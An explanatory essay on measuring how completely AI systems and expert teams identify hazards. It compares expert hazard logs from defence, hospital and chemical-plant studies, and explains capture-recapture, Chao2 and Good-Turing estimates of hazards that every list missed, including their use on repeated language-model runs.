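*SAFARI*, a benchmark for hazard analysis of cars, reports some of the strongest results for a model judge. Its judge, Qwen3.6-Max, scores each answer from 1 to 5 on features such as whether the causal chain agrees with the expert's version. On 180 answers, its scores correlated at 0.81 to 0.95 with those of certified safety engineers. To check whether the judge favoured models from its own family, the researchers had GPT-5.5 rescore the answers from two Qwen models, and the correlations with the engineers' scores changed by at most 0.027.

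But each answer in *SAFARI* comes with the reference it belongs to, so the judge doesn't have to find the match. With two lists of 20 hazards, a judge has to consider 400 pairs, and one wrong match can cause another. If it matches a trip over the robot's cable on the first list with a trip over the rug on the second, the rug hazard on the first list loses its correct match. The judge also has to recognise when an item has no match or more than one.

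A high correlation also doesn't rule out leniency. A judge that gave every answer exactly one point more than the engineers did would correlate perfectly with them. In matching, that leniency would turn near misses into matches and raise the coverage.

### What to publish with a coverage figure

Anyone who publishes a coverage figure should give the matching method and its threshold, or the full instructions if a language model did the matching. Showing the result at slightly higher and lower thresholds also helps. Readers should know, for example, if coverage falls from 70% to 45% when the threshold moves from 0.5 to 0.6.

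Evaluators should also state how they count one-to-many matches, and they can often give a range. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) does something similar when it estimates harm from incident reports, using only full matches for the lower bound and adding partial matches for the upper bound. For the lists of 10 and 8 hazards, evaluators could report 50% coverage if the group of three doesn't count and 75% if it counts as one hazard.

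People should also check a sample of the judge's decisions without seeing what it decided. The sample has to include rejected pairs, since judges have tended to err by rejecting true matches. Agreement between the people matters too, because it shows how much agreement to expect from a model. In the incident-monitoring study, κ for identifying the subject of reports about injuries from self-driving vehicles was 0.67 between people and 0.77 between the model and people, which might have looked mediocre without the human comparison. The researchers set aside one perfect score between a model and a person because the person might have seen the model's answers. Publishing the matched pairs would let readers who disagree with a match recalculate the coverage.

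## What separate expert teams find and miss

An AI's hazard list for a home-care robot might cover 70% of the hazards on an expert team's list. Whether that is a good score depends on how many of those hazards a second expert team would have listed. Few studies measure this, because it requires paying for the same analysis twice.

### Two contractors, one requirement

The "excessive noise" and "human error" examples came from a project in which the UK Ministry of Defence was funding two rival contractors to design the same equipment for a land vehicle. Caseley and colleagues compared the contractors' hazard logs. Both contractors worked from the same user requirement and safety standard, and both used HAZOP along with checklists and experience from similar projects. Contractor 1 spent 344 hours on three tasks related to hazard identification, and Contractor 2 spent 350. A ministry assessor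 judged the two contractors' main safety engineers to be of a similar standard.

| Stage | Contractor 1's hazards | Contractor 2's hazards | Shared | Contractor 1's coverage of Contractor 2's log | Contractor 2's coverage of Contractor 1's log |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Midpoint, with enhancements | 46 | 40 | 22 | 55% | 48% |
| Midpoint, without enhancements | 45 | 33 | 22 | 67% | 49% |
| End | 40 | 41 | 35 | 85% | 88% |

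The enhancements were extra features that the customer considered and later abandoned. Even excluding them, 34 hazards appeared in only one of the two logs at the midpoint, and 11 did at the end.

Caseley and colleagues suggest that the contractors' hazard identification had matured, which is probably part of the explanation. Contractor 2's log grew by 8 hazards, but Contractor 1's shrank by 5, and the number of different hazards across both logs fell from 56 to 46. That number would not have fallen if the contractors had only been filling gaps. Some entries must have disappeared, merged with others or gained a match that the midpoint auditor had not seen. A different auditor compared the final logs and may have matched entries more generously.

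The two contractors' designs differed, so a hazard that only one of them listed is not always an omission by the other. If only one design had a hydraulic lift, for example, only that contractor should list a burst hose. Caseley and colleagues say that such differences explain some of the mismatch between the lists. But the ministry told the winning contractor about some hazards it might have missed, so the ministry evidently thought that some of the omissions were real.

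The contractors also disagreed about the severity of 12 of the 35 shared hazards. Their ratings were one category apart on 7, two apart on 3, and three apart on 2, where one contractor called the hazard negligible and the other called it catastrophic. Most of these disagreements had a reasonable explanation, such as one design using more toxic materials. But a measure of coverage weighted by severity is likely to depend on whose ratings it uses.

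### Suokas's three measures

The Finnish researcher Jouko Suokas had tried to put such comparisons on a scientific footing two decades earlier. Suokas, in *On the reliability and validity of safety analysis*, his 1985 dissertation, tested HAZOP and a method called work safety analysis. He had analysts study the same object independently, compared their results with those of other methods, and then compared them with records of actual accidents. Suokas (1988), in *Evaluation of the Quality of Safety and Risk Analysis*, proposed a measure for each kind of comparison. As Caseley and colleagues give them, the formulas are:

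reliability = hazards that one person or team identified ÷ all hazards that anyone in the experiment identified

search-pattern coverage = hazards that users of a method identified ÷ all hazards in the experiment that the method is meant to look for

validity = hazards in accident reports that users of the method also identified ÷ all hazards in accident reports

Suokas called the second measure "coverage", but it can give a higher score than coverage as defined earlier. A method that looks only for equipment failures isn't marked down for missing a hazard caused by poor staff training, so its search-pattern coverage could be 100% even if it missed half of the hazards on a broader reference list.

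Caseley and colleagues report that, in Suokas's work, HAZOP found 89% of what it was designed to look for (search-pattern coverage) and 71% of the hazards in the accident reports (validity). They do not give the number of hazards or accidents behind either percentage. Suokas and Pyy (1988), in *Evaluation of the validity of four hazard identification methods with event descriptions*, reported a lower validity of 55% for four methods together, including HAZOP. However, the researchers judged which causes the methods would have identified and did not have teams carry out the analyses.

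Reliability in the HAZOP experiments reached 100% for hazards in only one of three studies. It fell as low as 50% when Suokas also counted deviations and lasting conditions that make accidents more likely.

Reliability can overstate agreement between teams because each team's own hazards are part of the total it is scored against. Two teams that each list 50 hazards, with none in common, would both have a reliability of 50%. At the defence project's midpoint, Contractor 1's reliability was 80% without the enhancements, although Contractor 2 had listed fewer than half of Contractor 1's hazards. The share of one team's list that another team also found is easier to interpret.

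### Two hospital teams

On that measure, two teams at a London hospital trust did much worse than the contractors. In *Promoting patient safety using Failure Mode and Effect Analysis (FMEA)*, Shebl (2010) had both teams study how staff give vancomycin and gentamicin to adult inpatients. Doses of these antibiotics have to suit the patient's kidney function, and too much can damage the kidneys or hearing. In FMEA, a team maps a process step by step and lists how each step could fail, why, and with what effect.

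Each team had seven members, including at least one senior doctor, a pharmacist and a nurse. Shebl gave both teams the same start and end points, and the same leader and facilitator ran the meetings without joining the discussion. One team, here called the laboratory team, included a laboratory manager, and the other, the pharmacy team, had four pharmacists.

| What the teams listed | Laboratory team | Pharmacy team | Shared |
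|---|---|---|---|
| Failures | 50 | 50 | 17 |
| Causes | 21 | 32 | 10 |
| Recommendations | 26 | 39 | 9 |

The teams broadly agreed on how the process worked but differed on what could go wrong. Both mapped the process from the decision to prescribe, through giving the drug and monitoring the patient, to the decision to stop or continue.

Shebl describes the overlap in failures as 17%, or 17 out of the combined 100. This understates the agreement, because two identical lists of 50 would score only 50%. Some matches also involved more than one item on a list. For example, the laboratory team listed the wrong rate and the wrong route separately, and Shebl matched both to one item on the pharmacy team's list, failure to give the drug correctly. When every matched item is counted, the pharmacy team covered 18 of the laboratory team's 50 failures (36%), and the laboratory team covered 19 of the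 pharmacy team's 50 (38%).

The teams then scored each failure from 1 to 10 for severity, probability and how hard it would be to detect. Multiplying the three scores gives a risk priority number, which hospitals use to decide what to fix first. The pharmacy team's numbers were much higher, with a maximum of 576 compared with the laboratory team's 168. If the hospital had acted only on failures with a number of 200 or more, it would have acted on none of the laboratory team's.

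No failure was in both teams' top five, partly because the teams scored failures differently. Both listed giving a dose at the wrong time, but the pharmacy team scored it 576 and the laboratory team scored it 100. But only three of the ten failures in the two top fives had any match on the other team's list. The laboratory team's top five included failing to check the patient's kidney function before prescribing and failing to take it into account. Neither failure is in Shebl's table of shared failures, although the pharmacy team's map included a step for checking kidney function.

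Some failures were missing from both lists. Shebl, Franklin and Barber (2012) report in *Failure mode and effects analysis outputs* that neither team listed omitted doses, the most common type of failure in the trust's own incident reports on these drugs. A consultant who reviewed the results afterwards named other important gaps, including checking for allergies and recording the patient's weight and age. The researchers had asked 56 staff to comment, but only three did.

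### Seven analyses of one ammonia store

A much larger comparison, the ASSURANCE project (1998–2001), seems to support the opposite conclusion. Seven teams from six European countries analysed the risks of the same ammonia store. The site had a refrigerated tank holding 15,000 tonnes, ten smaller pressurised tanks, a pipeline, and terminals for ships and trucks (Lauridsen, Kozine and colleagues, 2002, *Assessment of Uncertainties in Risk Analysis of Chemical Establishments*). The teams shared the plant's documents, one site visit and a long question-and-answer session.

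The teams looked for hazards in different ways. Some started from a major accident and worked backwards to its causes. Others used HAZOP or similar methods to check whether individual deviations or failures could lead to one. Still others divided the plant into areas and went through possible releases, usually with a checklist. Lauridsen and colleagues found that the scenarios the teams selected differed substantially in detail, but every team had identified the most important hazardous events.

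This is good evidence that competent teams will not overlook a burst ammonia tank. It is weaker evidence about how complete a team's hazard list is, because the teams were looking for accidents likely to cause damage beyond the site. When they chose scenarios to study further, most teams discarded everything in the lowest category of consequences, however likely it was. The project also left out detailed analysis of human and managerial factors, where the hospital teams found many of their failures. The coordinators did not publish the full comparison of the teams' scenarios, so outsiders cannot count how many each team missed.

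Lauridsen and colleagues warn against reading too much into the agreement. They rated differences in hazard identification as a fairly small source of uncertainty in the calculated risk, giving them two stars, compared with five for the definition of a scenario. But they add in a footnote that applying this rating to accident prevention would be misleading, because the methods differ greatly in their ability to identify hazards and preventive measures. A planner deciding how far to keep houses from the store mainly needs to know about the largest releases, while an engineer trying to prevent a release needs to know which valve, hose or mistaken step could cause it.

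Even when all seven teams studied the same accident, their estimates of its likelihood could differ widely. For a break in the connection between a truck and its unloading arm, the highest estimate was more than 10,000 times the lowest. But the six teams that calculated probabilities largely agreed on which accidents were most and least likely.

### HAZOPs at identical plants

Schmidt and Herbig (2019), in *PHAs at Identical Plants*, compared the hazard and operability studies (HAZOPs) for two processes, each of which ran at several sites. They found that a hazard was as likely to be recognised at only one site as at all of them.

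A simple model gives a sense of how much each site would have to miss for this to happen. Let *n* be the number of sites and *q* the chance that the team at any one site lists a given hazard. Suppose that all hazards are equally easy to find and that the teams work independently. Then

chance that exactly one site lists the hazard = *n* × *q* × (1 − *q*)^(*n* − 1)

chance that every site lists it = *q*^*n*

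The two are equal when *q* ÷ (1 − *q*) = *n*^(1 ÷ (*n* − 1)). With three sites, *q* is about 63%, and with five sites it is about 60%. So we would expect this finding if each team listed somewhat less than two thirds of the hazards. This is only a rough guide, because real hazards vary in how easy they are to find and, as Schmidt and Herbig acknowledge, "identical" plants rarely are identical.

The Process Improvement Institute, a consultancy that leads HAZOPs, reports more reassuring results. At several sites, it had two equally expert teams study the same unit. Their findings overlapped by 80%, and each team missed only 5% of the major accident scenarios that the other found. The consultancy publishes no data with these figures and doesn't say how it calculated the overlap. It also sets demanding conditions for a good HAZOP, including up-to-date drawings, an experienced leader and team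 members from the unit itself, so the figures may describe HAZOP at its best.

### Why the lists differ

Some of the disagreement begins when each team decides what to analyse, before it looks for hazards. In the ASSURANCE project, seven teams received the same drawings of the pipe that feeds ammonia into the store. When they estimated how often the pipe would break, one team counted 10 metres of it and another counted 1,000. For the refrigerated tank, one team assumed that only the roof would rupture. Teams that set such different boundaries can produce different hazard lists even if no team misses anything inside its own boundary.

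How a team divides up the system also affects what it finds. The laboratory team made laboratory analysis a separate step, and the pharmacy team included two reviews by a pharmacist. Shebl suggests that this reflected who was on each team. People can look for failures in each separate step, so a team probably finds more in the parts of a process that its members know best. The level of detail varies widely in practice. *Healthcare Application of Failure Mode and Effect Analysis (FMEA)*, a 2025 review, found that the number of failures per study ranged from 1 to 388, with a mean of about 63. Differences in the size of hospital processes surely can't explain all of that range.

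More experienced analysts don't always find more hazards. Caseley and colleagues mention that, in one of Suokas's cases, the most experienced analyst found the fewest. Suokas attributed many omissions to the search methods used in HAZOP and work safety analysis, which he considered closer to rules of thumb than to algorithms. For example, analysts using the guide word "more" know to consider too much flow, but they have to think of the possible causes themselves.

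Time also limits what teams find. The hospital teams had four 90-minute meetings to map the process, list 50 failures, score them and recommend changes. *Testing Failure Mode and Effect Analysis* reports that staff in children's and adolescents' hospital care proposed 19 topics for FMEA over six months and completed 8. They dropped 7 of the others because participants had no time. The defence contractors had much longer, and their logs agreed far better at the end than at the midpoint. This fits the idea that more work brings lists closer together, but the change of auditor makes it hard to say by how much.

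The Process Improvement Institute, a consultancy, thinks the biggest cause of missed scenarios is that teams do not analyse start-up, shutdown and maintenance. It says that 70% to 80% of major accidents happen outside routine operation, and that more than 80% of the thousands of HAZOPs it has audited omit this analysis. These are the consultancy's own figures, but Rushton and colleagues also found that offshore operators varied in how far they examined non-routine operations.

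An omission like this can increase the agreement between teams. Suppose two teams analyse a home-care robot only while it is helping someone to stand. Both may list the same 20 hazards and get perfect scores against each other, but neither list will include what happens when a cleaner moves the robot while it is charging. Comparing teams with each other therefore makes them look more complete than they are when they share the same boundaries, and less complete when their boundaries differ.

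### Missing hazards or missing detail

These findings could mean either that expert teams miss a large share of the hazards, or that they find the same important hazards and differ mainly in the details.

ASSURANCE and the Process Improvement Institute's paired studies support the second reading. So do the many differences in wording and grouping that look like differences in content, as in the "human error" example. Because the designs in the defence project differed, some unmatched hazards there were not omissions.

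But the level of detail cannot explain the hospital results, because prescribing without checking a patient's kidney function and missing a dose are both serious, specific failures. The defence logs also differed over hazards as basic as excessive vibration and inadequate ventilation. Caseley and colleagues call these hazards seemingly obvious and take the differences as a sign of how hard it is to identify even simple hazards.

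Teams also disagree about which hazards are important, so it is difficult to say that they agree on the important ones. The contractors gave different severities to a third of the hazards they shared. In *Evaluation of failure modes and effect analysis for routine risk assessment*, a study of lung radiotherapy at a UK centre, team members scored 34 failures individually before they met. For half of the failures, their scores for severity, likelihood or detectability varied by more than 5 points on a 10-point scale. If the important failures are the ones a team ranks highest, the two hospital teams had none in common.

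Each reading seems right for a different kind of system. Teams are likely to agree on large physical accidents at a plant whose dangers are well known, because thousands of tonnes of ammonia can escape from only a limited number of places. They agree much less about processes that involve many people and many small decisions. A robot that helps elderly people in their homes probably has more in common with the hospital than with the ammonia store. Every team will list the fall, but fewer will think of harms involving the oxygen tube or the cleaner.

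### A human baseline

The evidence gives a wide range for how much of one expert team's list another team will cover.

| Comparison | Share of the other team's list |
|---|---|
| Hospital teams (Shebl) | 36% and 38% |
| Defence contractors at the midpoint, without enhancements (Caseley and colleagues) | 49% and 67% |
| Teams at identical plants (rough calculation from Schmidt and Herbig) | About 60% |
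| Paired HAZOPs (Process Improvement Institute) | About 80% of findings and 95% of major scenarios |
| Defence contractors at the end (Caseley and colleagues) | 85% and 88% |

Research on building sites had similar results with a different kind of reference list. *Safety Hazard Identification on Construction Projects* compared the hazards identified in method statements, the documents that describe how workers will carry out a job, with those that the statements should have included given current knowledge. The highest level of hazard identification was 90% on a nuclear project, 73% on a railway project and 67% on a third project. On each project, no more than 6.7% of the method statements identified every hazard.

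For a mature engineering analysis with hundreds of hours behind it, 85% seems a reasonable estimate of the share of hazards a competent team will find. Caseley and colleagues think that identifying about that share early in a project may be realistic. For a few short meetings about a process that depends on people, the evidence better supports a figure between a third and a half. Both figures are uncertain because the first rests mainly on one pair of contractors and the second on one pair of hospital teams. Changing the matching rule could also move either figure by ten points or more.

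An AI that covered 60% of the pharmacy team's failures would have done much better than the laboratory team, but one that covered 60% of Contractor 2's final log would have fallen well short of Contractor 1. These comparisons are fair only if the lists are of similar length or the evaluator also reports precision.

These percentages probably overstate the share of all hazards that a team finds. A hazard that both teams miss, such as an omitted dose, is on neither list, so it doesn't lower either score. If some hazards are hard for everyone to find, a team will cover a larger share of another team's list than of everything that could go wrong.

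## Estimating the hazards that no list contains

The overlap between two teams' lists gives some idea of how many hazards both have missed. If the teams work separately and find nearly the same hazards, there are probably few left to find, but if their lists barely overlap, there are probably many. A method called capture-recapture uses the overlap to estimate how many. Biologists use it to count animals. They catch some, tag them and let them go, then catch a second group and check how many have tags.

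### Estimating a total from two lists

Let *n1* and *n2* be the lengths of two hazard lists, *n12* the number of hazards on both, and *N* the unknown total. If the first team was equally likely to find any hazard, its share of the second team's list should be about the same as its share of all hazards:

*n12* ÷ *n2* ≈ *n1* ÷ *N*

Solving for *N* gives

*N* ≈ *n1* × *n2* ÷ *n12*

Caseley and colleagues applied this method to the final logs of the two defence contractors, which listed 40 and 41 hazards, 35 of them in both. The estimated total is 40 × 41 ÷ 35 = 46.9 hazards. The contractors had found 46 different hazards between them, so less than one should be missing from both logs.

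By this estimate, Contractor 1 found 85% of all hazards, the same share it found of the hazards in Contractor 2's log. The two figures always match because the formula treats the other team's list as a fair sample of all hazards. If the list isn't a fair sample, the estimate will be wrong.

The simple formula is biased when the lists are short. *Inferring the size of the causal universe* (Berenberg and Bagrow, 2018) uses a version that corrects for this and also gives a standard deviation. For the final logs, it gives an estimate of 47.2 hazards, with a standard deviation of 1.3. For the midpoint logs, without the abandoned enhancements, the estimate is 69.1, with a standard deviation of 6.7. The equipment is unlikely to have lost almost a third of its hazards between the two comparisons, and chance alone doesn't easily explain the gap. The contractors had also revised their logs, and a different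 auditor had matched them. The standard deviations don't account for either change.

The formula works only if both lists cover the same system within the same boundary and someone matches their entries correctly. The entries also have to be valid, because an imaginary hazard on one list usually has no match on the other and raises the estimate. The teams have to work independently, because if both start from the same checklist, part of the overlap comes from the checklist. At least one team also has to be equally likely to find every hazard.

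The last assumption is the hardest to satisfy. Caseley and colleagues give the example of a team that lists 30 hazards and another that lists 20, all of them among the 30. The formula gives a total of 30. The first team may have found everything, or the second may have done a cursory job and found only the obvious hazards.

### Easy hazards and hard hazards

Suppose a home-care robot has 100 hazards, 50 easy to find and 50 hard. Any team has a 0.9 chance of finding each easy hazard, such as a fall, and a 0.1 chance of finding each hard one, such as an oxygen tube catching on the robot's arm. On average, a team finds 45 easy hazards and 5 hard ones, 50 in total.

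Two such teams, working independently, both find 50 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 40.5 easy hazards and 50 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.5 hard ones. The estimated total is 50 × 50 ÷ 41 = 61, so each team's list appears 82% complete when it is 50% complete. Together the teams have found 59 different hazards, so the formula implies that 2 are missing when 41 actually are.

The opposite error is also possible. Suppose half the hazards are mechanical and half involve people's behaviour. A team of engineers finds 90% of the mechanical hazards and 10% of the behavioural ones, and a team of nurses does the reverse.

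| Who finds what | Hazards per team | Shared | Different hazards found | Estimated total | True total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every hazard is equally easy (0.5) | 50 | 25 | 75 | 100 | 100 |
| The same hazards are easy for both teams | 50 | 41 | 59 | 61 | 100 |
| Hazards easy for one team are hard for the other | 50 | 9 | 91 | 278 | 100 |

The engineers and nurses have found the most hazards and get the most alarming estimate, while the two similar teams have found the fewest and get the most reassuring one. Let *a* and *b* be the chances that the first and second team find a particular hazard. Then, roughly,

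estimated total = true total × (average of *a* × average of *b*) ÷ average of (*a* × *b*)

When the same hazards are easy for both teams to find, their lists overlap more than they would if the teams found hazards independently, so the estimate of how many hazards both teams missed is too low.

Two lists are not enough to determine which row of the table applies. They provide three counts: hazards only on the first list, hazards only on the second, and hazards on both. The formula uses all three to work out three unknowns (the total and each team's chance of finding a hazard), so no data are left to test whether the hazards were equally easy to find.

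The defence contractors were probably closer to the second row than the third, since they used similar methods. Berenberg and Bagrow's own data may be closer to the third. They compared three collections of statements such as "virus causes sickness" and estimated that people use about 293,000 different causes and effects in such statements, of which the collections contained 5.8%. But one collection, drawn from Wikidata, had many proper names of things such as chemicals and events, and another came from crowd workers who mostly wrote short everyday terms. Collections that cover different subjects will overlap little even if each one is complete, which would make the estimated total too high.

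### Using many lists

With more lists, the hazards that appear on only one or two of them help to estimate how many are missing from all of them. A hazard that appears only once was nearly missed, so there are probably others like it that were missed. Hazards on every list reveal almost nothing about what is missing, as *Estimating and comparing microbial diversity in the presence of sequencing errors* explains for abundant species.

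The statistician Anne Chao turned this into a family of estimators. The one for lists, known as Chao2, uses the number of lists *m*, the number of different hazards found *S*, the number that appear on exactly one list *Q1*, and the number that appear on exactly two *Q2*:

estimated total = *S* + ((*m* − 1) ÷ *m*) × *Q1*² ÷ (2 × *Q2*)

Suppose ten runs of a language model produce 60 different hazards, of which 18 appear in only one run and 9 in exactly two. The estimated total is 60 + (9 ÷ 10) × 18² ÷ (2 × 9) = 76.2, so about 16 hazards are missing from all ten runs.

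To see where the formula comes from, suppose that each of *N* hazards has the same chance *q* of appearing on any one list. The expected numbers on no list, one list and two lists are

*Q0* = *N* × (1 − *q*)^*m*

*Q1* = *N* × *m* × *q* × (1 − *q*)^(*m* − 1)

*Q2* = *N* × (*m* × (*m* − 1) ÷ 2) × *q*² × (1 − *q*)^(*m* − 2)

Squaring *Q1* and dividing by *Q2* cancels *q*² and leaves *Q0* × 2*m* ÷ (*m* − 1). Rearranging this gives the number of missing hazards, *Q0*, in terms of *Q1* and *Q2*, which anyone can count. When some hazards are easier to find than others, the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality shows that *Q0* is at least this large, so the formula gives a lower bound on the expected total. Böhme (2018), in *STADS*, adds that the estimate is unbiased if the undetected hazards are about as hard to find as those that appear once.

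Ten lists give a much better estimate than two for the robot with 50 easy and 50 hard hazards. On average, ten teams find 83 different hazards, with about 19 on exactly one list and 10 on exactly two, and the estimate is 100, the correct total. The estimate is accurate because the 17 missing hazards are just as hard to find as the hard ones the teams found.

But if there are also 50 hazards that each team has only a 1 in 1,000 chance of finding, the true total rises to 150 while the estimate rises only to 101, because the ten teams will usually find none of the extra hazards. *Saved in translation?*, which uses a Chao estimator to study lost medieval literature, defends the approach by arguing that a reliable lower bound is worth more than an inaccurate point estimate. That seems right for hazards too, as long as nobody reports the lower bound as the total.

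Matching mistakes can also push the estimate too high. If the matcher in the ten-run example fails to recognise one of the hazards that appears twice, it counts that hazard as two that each appear once. *Q1* becomes 20, *Q2* becomes 8 and the estimate rises from 76 to 83.5. Biologists have a similar problem with DNA. *A comprehensive review and evaluation of species richness estimation* (Schmitz and Rahmann, 2025) notes that sequences seen only once are likely to be errors and that researchers often remove them before estimating. Removing every hazard that appears once would discard the ones the method needs, so people have to check them individually.

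### The probability of something new

The Good-Turing method estimates a probability instead of a number of hazards. Given *n* observations, of which *f1* are the only one of their kind, the chance that the next observation will be of a new kind is about

*f1* ÷ *n*

Of the *n* observations in the sample, *f1* are of a kind that appears only once. Each of these would have been new to someone who had seen only the other observations. Their share of the sample, *f1* ÷ *n*, estimates the unseen probability mass, which is the total probability of all the kinds that nobody has observed.

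For lists, Böhme gives a version that divides the number of hazards appearing once by the total number of mentions. If the ten runs mention hazards 240 times in all, the unseen mass is 18 ÷ 240, or 7.5%. Chao2 implies that at least 21% of the hazards are missing. Both figures can be right, because the model rarely mentions the missing hazards.

A small unseen mass can consist of any number of rare hazards. A mass of 1% could be one hazard with a 1% chance of coming up, or a thousand with a 0.001% chance each. In an example from *Rarity of Singletons Matters* (Vipulanandan, Premaratne and Sarkar, 2026), a language model answers the same question 15 times and gives six different answers, three of them only once. The Good-Turing estimate of the unseen mass is 3 ÷ 15, or 20%, close to the 21% that the researchers set as the true value. They modelled that 21% as 21 unseen answers with a 1% chance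 each. Two of the answers appeared twice, so Chao's formula gives 3² ÷ (2 × 2) = 2.25 unseen answers, about a tenth of the number in their model.

Good-Turing estimates are also unstable with few observations, which is the main concern of Vipulanandan and colleagues. If one of the three answers seen only once had appeared a second time in place of a more common answer, the estimate would have fallen from 20% to 13%. *Estimating the size of a set using cascading exclusion* (2025) cites a proof that the average squared error for *n* independent observations is at most 1 ÷ *n*, however many kinds there are. With 100 observations, that allows a typical error of up to 10 percentage points, which is far too large to show that the unseen mass is below 1%.

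### What software testers learned

Böhme brought these methods to fuzzing, in which a program called a fuzzer feeds another program huge numbers of generated inputs to try to make it fail. Each route an input takes through the program counts as a species. In one test, a fuzzer called AFL ran for a week on libjpeg-turbo, a library that many browsers use to read images.

| Time | Paths found | Estimated share of all paths | Estimated total |
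|---|---|---|---|
| 12 hours | 4,944 | 77.6% | About 6,400 |
| 24 hours | About 5,100 | 97.9% | About 5,200 |
| 7 days | 5,392 | 99.7% | 5,408 |

The first estimate was too high, even though the formula is supposed to give a lower bound, and the second was below the number that AFL later found. One reason is that AFL keeps inputs that reach new code and builds on them, so the chance of reaching a particular path changes during the run, while the formula assumes it is constant.

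Böhme also warns of false plateaus, where discovery seems to be ending but the fuzzer then reaches a new part of the program. Ten minutes into the same kind of test, AFL had executed 70.5% of the program's statements. The extrapolation for five minutes later was 71.7%, but the actual figure was 83.3%. Similarly, a hazard team that had almost stopped finding hazards could start finding them again after receiving the robot's cleaning instructions.

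Any such estimate covers only the inputs that the fuzzer can generate. *An Upper Bound on the Probability* (Hernández-Suárez and Hernández-Cuevas, 2026) builds on this point by applying the same formula, *f1* ÷ *n*, to reports from people testing a product before release. The formula gives the chance that a fuzzer's next input does something new or, if the testers are a representative group of users, the chance that the next user meets a defect that nobody has reported, so ten defects behind an obscure menu matter less on this measure than one on the sign-in screen.

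The upper bound that Hernández-Suárez and Hernández-Cuevas call conservative is conservative only on average. In simulations with 20 equally common defects and 50 reports, their estimate averaged 8.1% and the true value averaged 7.7%, but the estimate was at least as high as the true value in only 57% of runs. A developer who wanted a dependable upper bound would have to add a margin.

The method also needs a record of every encounter with a hazard. A typical hazard log lists each hazard only once, no matter how many people have noticed it, so the formula would give an unseen mass of 100% for any log.

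### What repeated runs of one model measure

Running a language model many times is inexpensive and produces the kind of data these formulas need. But because the model is the sampler, the estimate covers only hazards that would eventually appear in its responses to the prompt used, and excludes any that it would never generate.

Li, Xin and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Unseen Capabilities*, show how large the difference can be. They asked each of nine models 3,000 times to name 50 human diseases and checked the answers against the Disease Ontology, a catalogue of 11,872 diseases. They then used a smoothed version of the Good-Turing method to predict how many more diseases each model would name if the questioning went on a hundred times as long.

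| Model | Diseases named | Estimated total the model could name | Share of the estimate already named | Share of the catalogue named |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 763 | 763 | 100% | 6% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 298 | 306 | 97% | 3% |
| GPT-4o | 589 | 1,096 | 54% | 5% |
| Llama 3 70B | 1,777 | 7,564 | 23% | 15% |

By this measure, Qwen2.5-7B had no more diseases to name, yet it had named only 6% of those in the catalogue. Llama named the most diseases of the four models, but its list looks the least complete. These models are old, and a current one would surely name more diseases, but a stronger model can also run out of new answers before it has covered the subject.

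The estimator seems to work well. When Li and colleagues hid part of the responses and predicted how many new theorems the hidden part contained, their predictions were close. Clearer instructions, requests for longer lists and more randomness in the model's choice of words all raised both the number of theorems seen and the estimated total. Rewording a request does not change how many theorems exist, so the estimated total must be a property of the model and the prompt together.

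Suppose the description in the home-care robot example never mentions that the woman uses oxygen. A model could produce a thousand lists that all omit the oxygen tube. Eventually every hazard it can produce would appear several times, *Q1* would fall to zero, and the formula would imply that nothing was missing. *The Statistical Compass* (2026) notes that people easily mistake unseen types for nonexistent ones, because what they have seen looks to them like everything there is.

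Adding other sources widens what the estimate covers but does not remove the limit. In *Articulation Upper Bounds for Language Models*, Spangher, Ho and colleagues (2026) use Chao's formula to estimate how many useful instructions for a prompt they have not yet found. They draw instructions from web searches, a model's suggestions and the output of an automatic prompt optimiser. They say the estimate covers only instructions that their own sampling process has not yet drawn, and that it tends to be too low.

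### When different models miss the same things

Using models from different companies helps to the extent that they miss different hazards, but there is a good deal of evidence that models' mistakes coincide. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, examined the answers of 71 models on one multiple-choice leaderboard and 349 on another. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on the first leaderboard and 42% on the second. Random choice among the wrong answers would have given 33% and 13%. Errors coincided more between models from the same company. They also coincided more between more accurate models, even those from different companies. Better models may therefore make a capture-recapture estimate less trustworthy even as they find more hazards.

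Later studies also found that models share errors. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that models that failed on questions about Colombian law chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) found that GPT-4.1 and several Claude models shared some wrong answers that each gave with high confidence, although it compared them on only 46 questions.

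Open-ended answers are a closer parallel to hazard lists. *Artificial Hivemind* (2025) compared more than 70 models and reported that different models often give strikingly similar answers to open-ended requests, sometimes with the same phrases. In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) dispute part of this, pointing out that two answers to the same request will look similar even when they express different ideas. Between 20% and 32% of pairs with different ideas exceeded the similarity threshold that *Artificial Hivemind* had used. The pairs in the original study exceeded it two to three times as often, so some of the effect remains.

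Schaeffer and colleagues also asked 15 models for a metaphor about time, 50 times each. A river appeared in 80.5% of the 750 responses, and 23 other images appeared in fewer than seven responses each. The rare images came largely from five models that often offered several metaphors. Of the 37 images, 26 never appeared in the 617 responses that gave only one metaphor. This is mildly encouraging because a hazard list also has several items, and asking for a long one may bring out ideas that a short one would leave out.

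None of these studies tested whether models omit the same hazards, and choosing the same wrong answer isn't quite the same as overlooking the same hazard. But if models do tend to omit the same hazards, the estimate will be too low. Suppose two models each find 60 of 100 hazards. If they worked independently, they would share 36, and the estimate would be 60 × 60 ÷ 36 = 100. If they share 50 because they learned from similar material, the estimate falls to 72. Together they have found 70 different hazards, so only 2 appear to be missing when 30 are. With many models, shared omissions mean that fewer hazards appear on just one list, which lowers the Chao2 estimate.

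Correlated errors may do less damage to the merged list than to the estimate. In the Colombian study, a majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, worse than the best single model at 90.5%, but at least one model was right on 98.4%. A merged hazard list can benefit from this because it can include a valid hazard that only one model found. The 98.4% somewhat overstates the models' ability, though, because when a question has only a few options, some model will often be right by luck.

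### Ways to improve the estimate

The most direct way to correct for unequal difficulty is to estimate each kind of hazard separately. In the example with engineers and nurses, the engineers find 45 mechanical hazards, the nurses find 5, and they share 4.5, which gives an estimate of 45 × 5 ÷ 4.5 = 50. The estimate for hazards involving people is also 50, so the total of 100 is correct. The same method works for easy and hard hazards if someone can tell in advance which are which. But the two similar teams share only half a hard hazard on average, so in most real cases they would share none and the formula would divide by zero.

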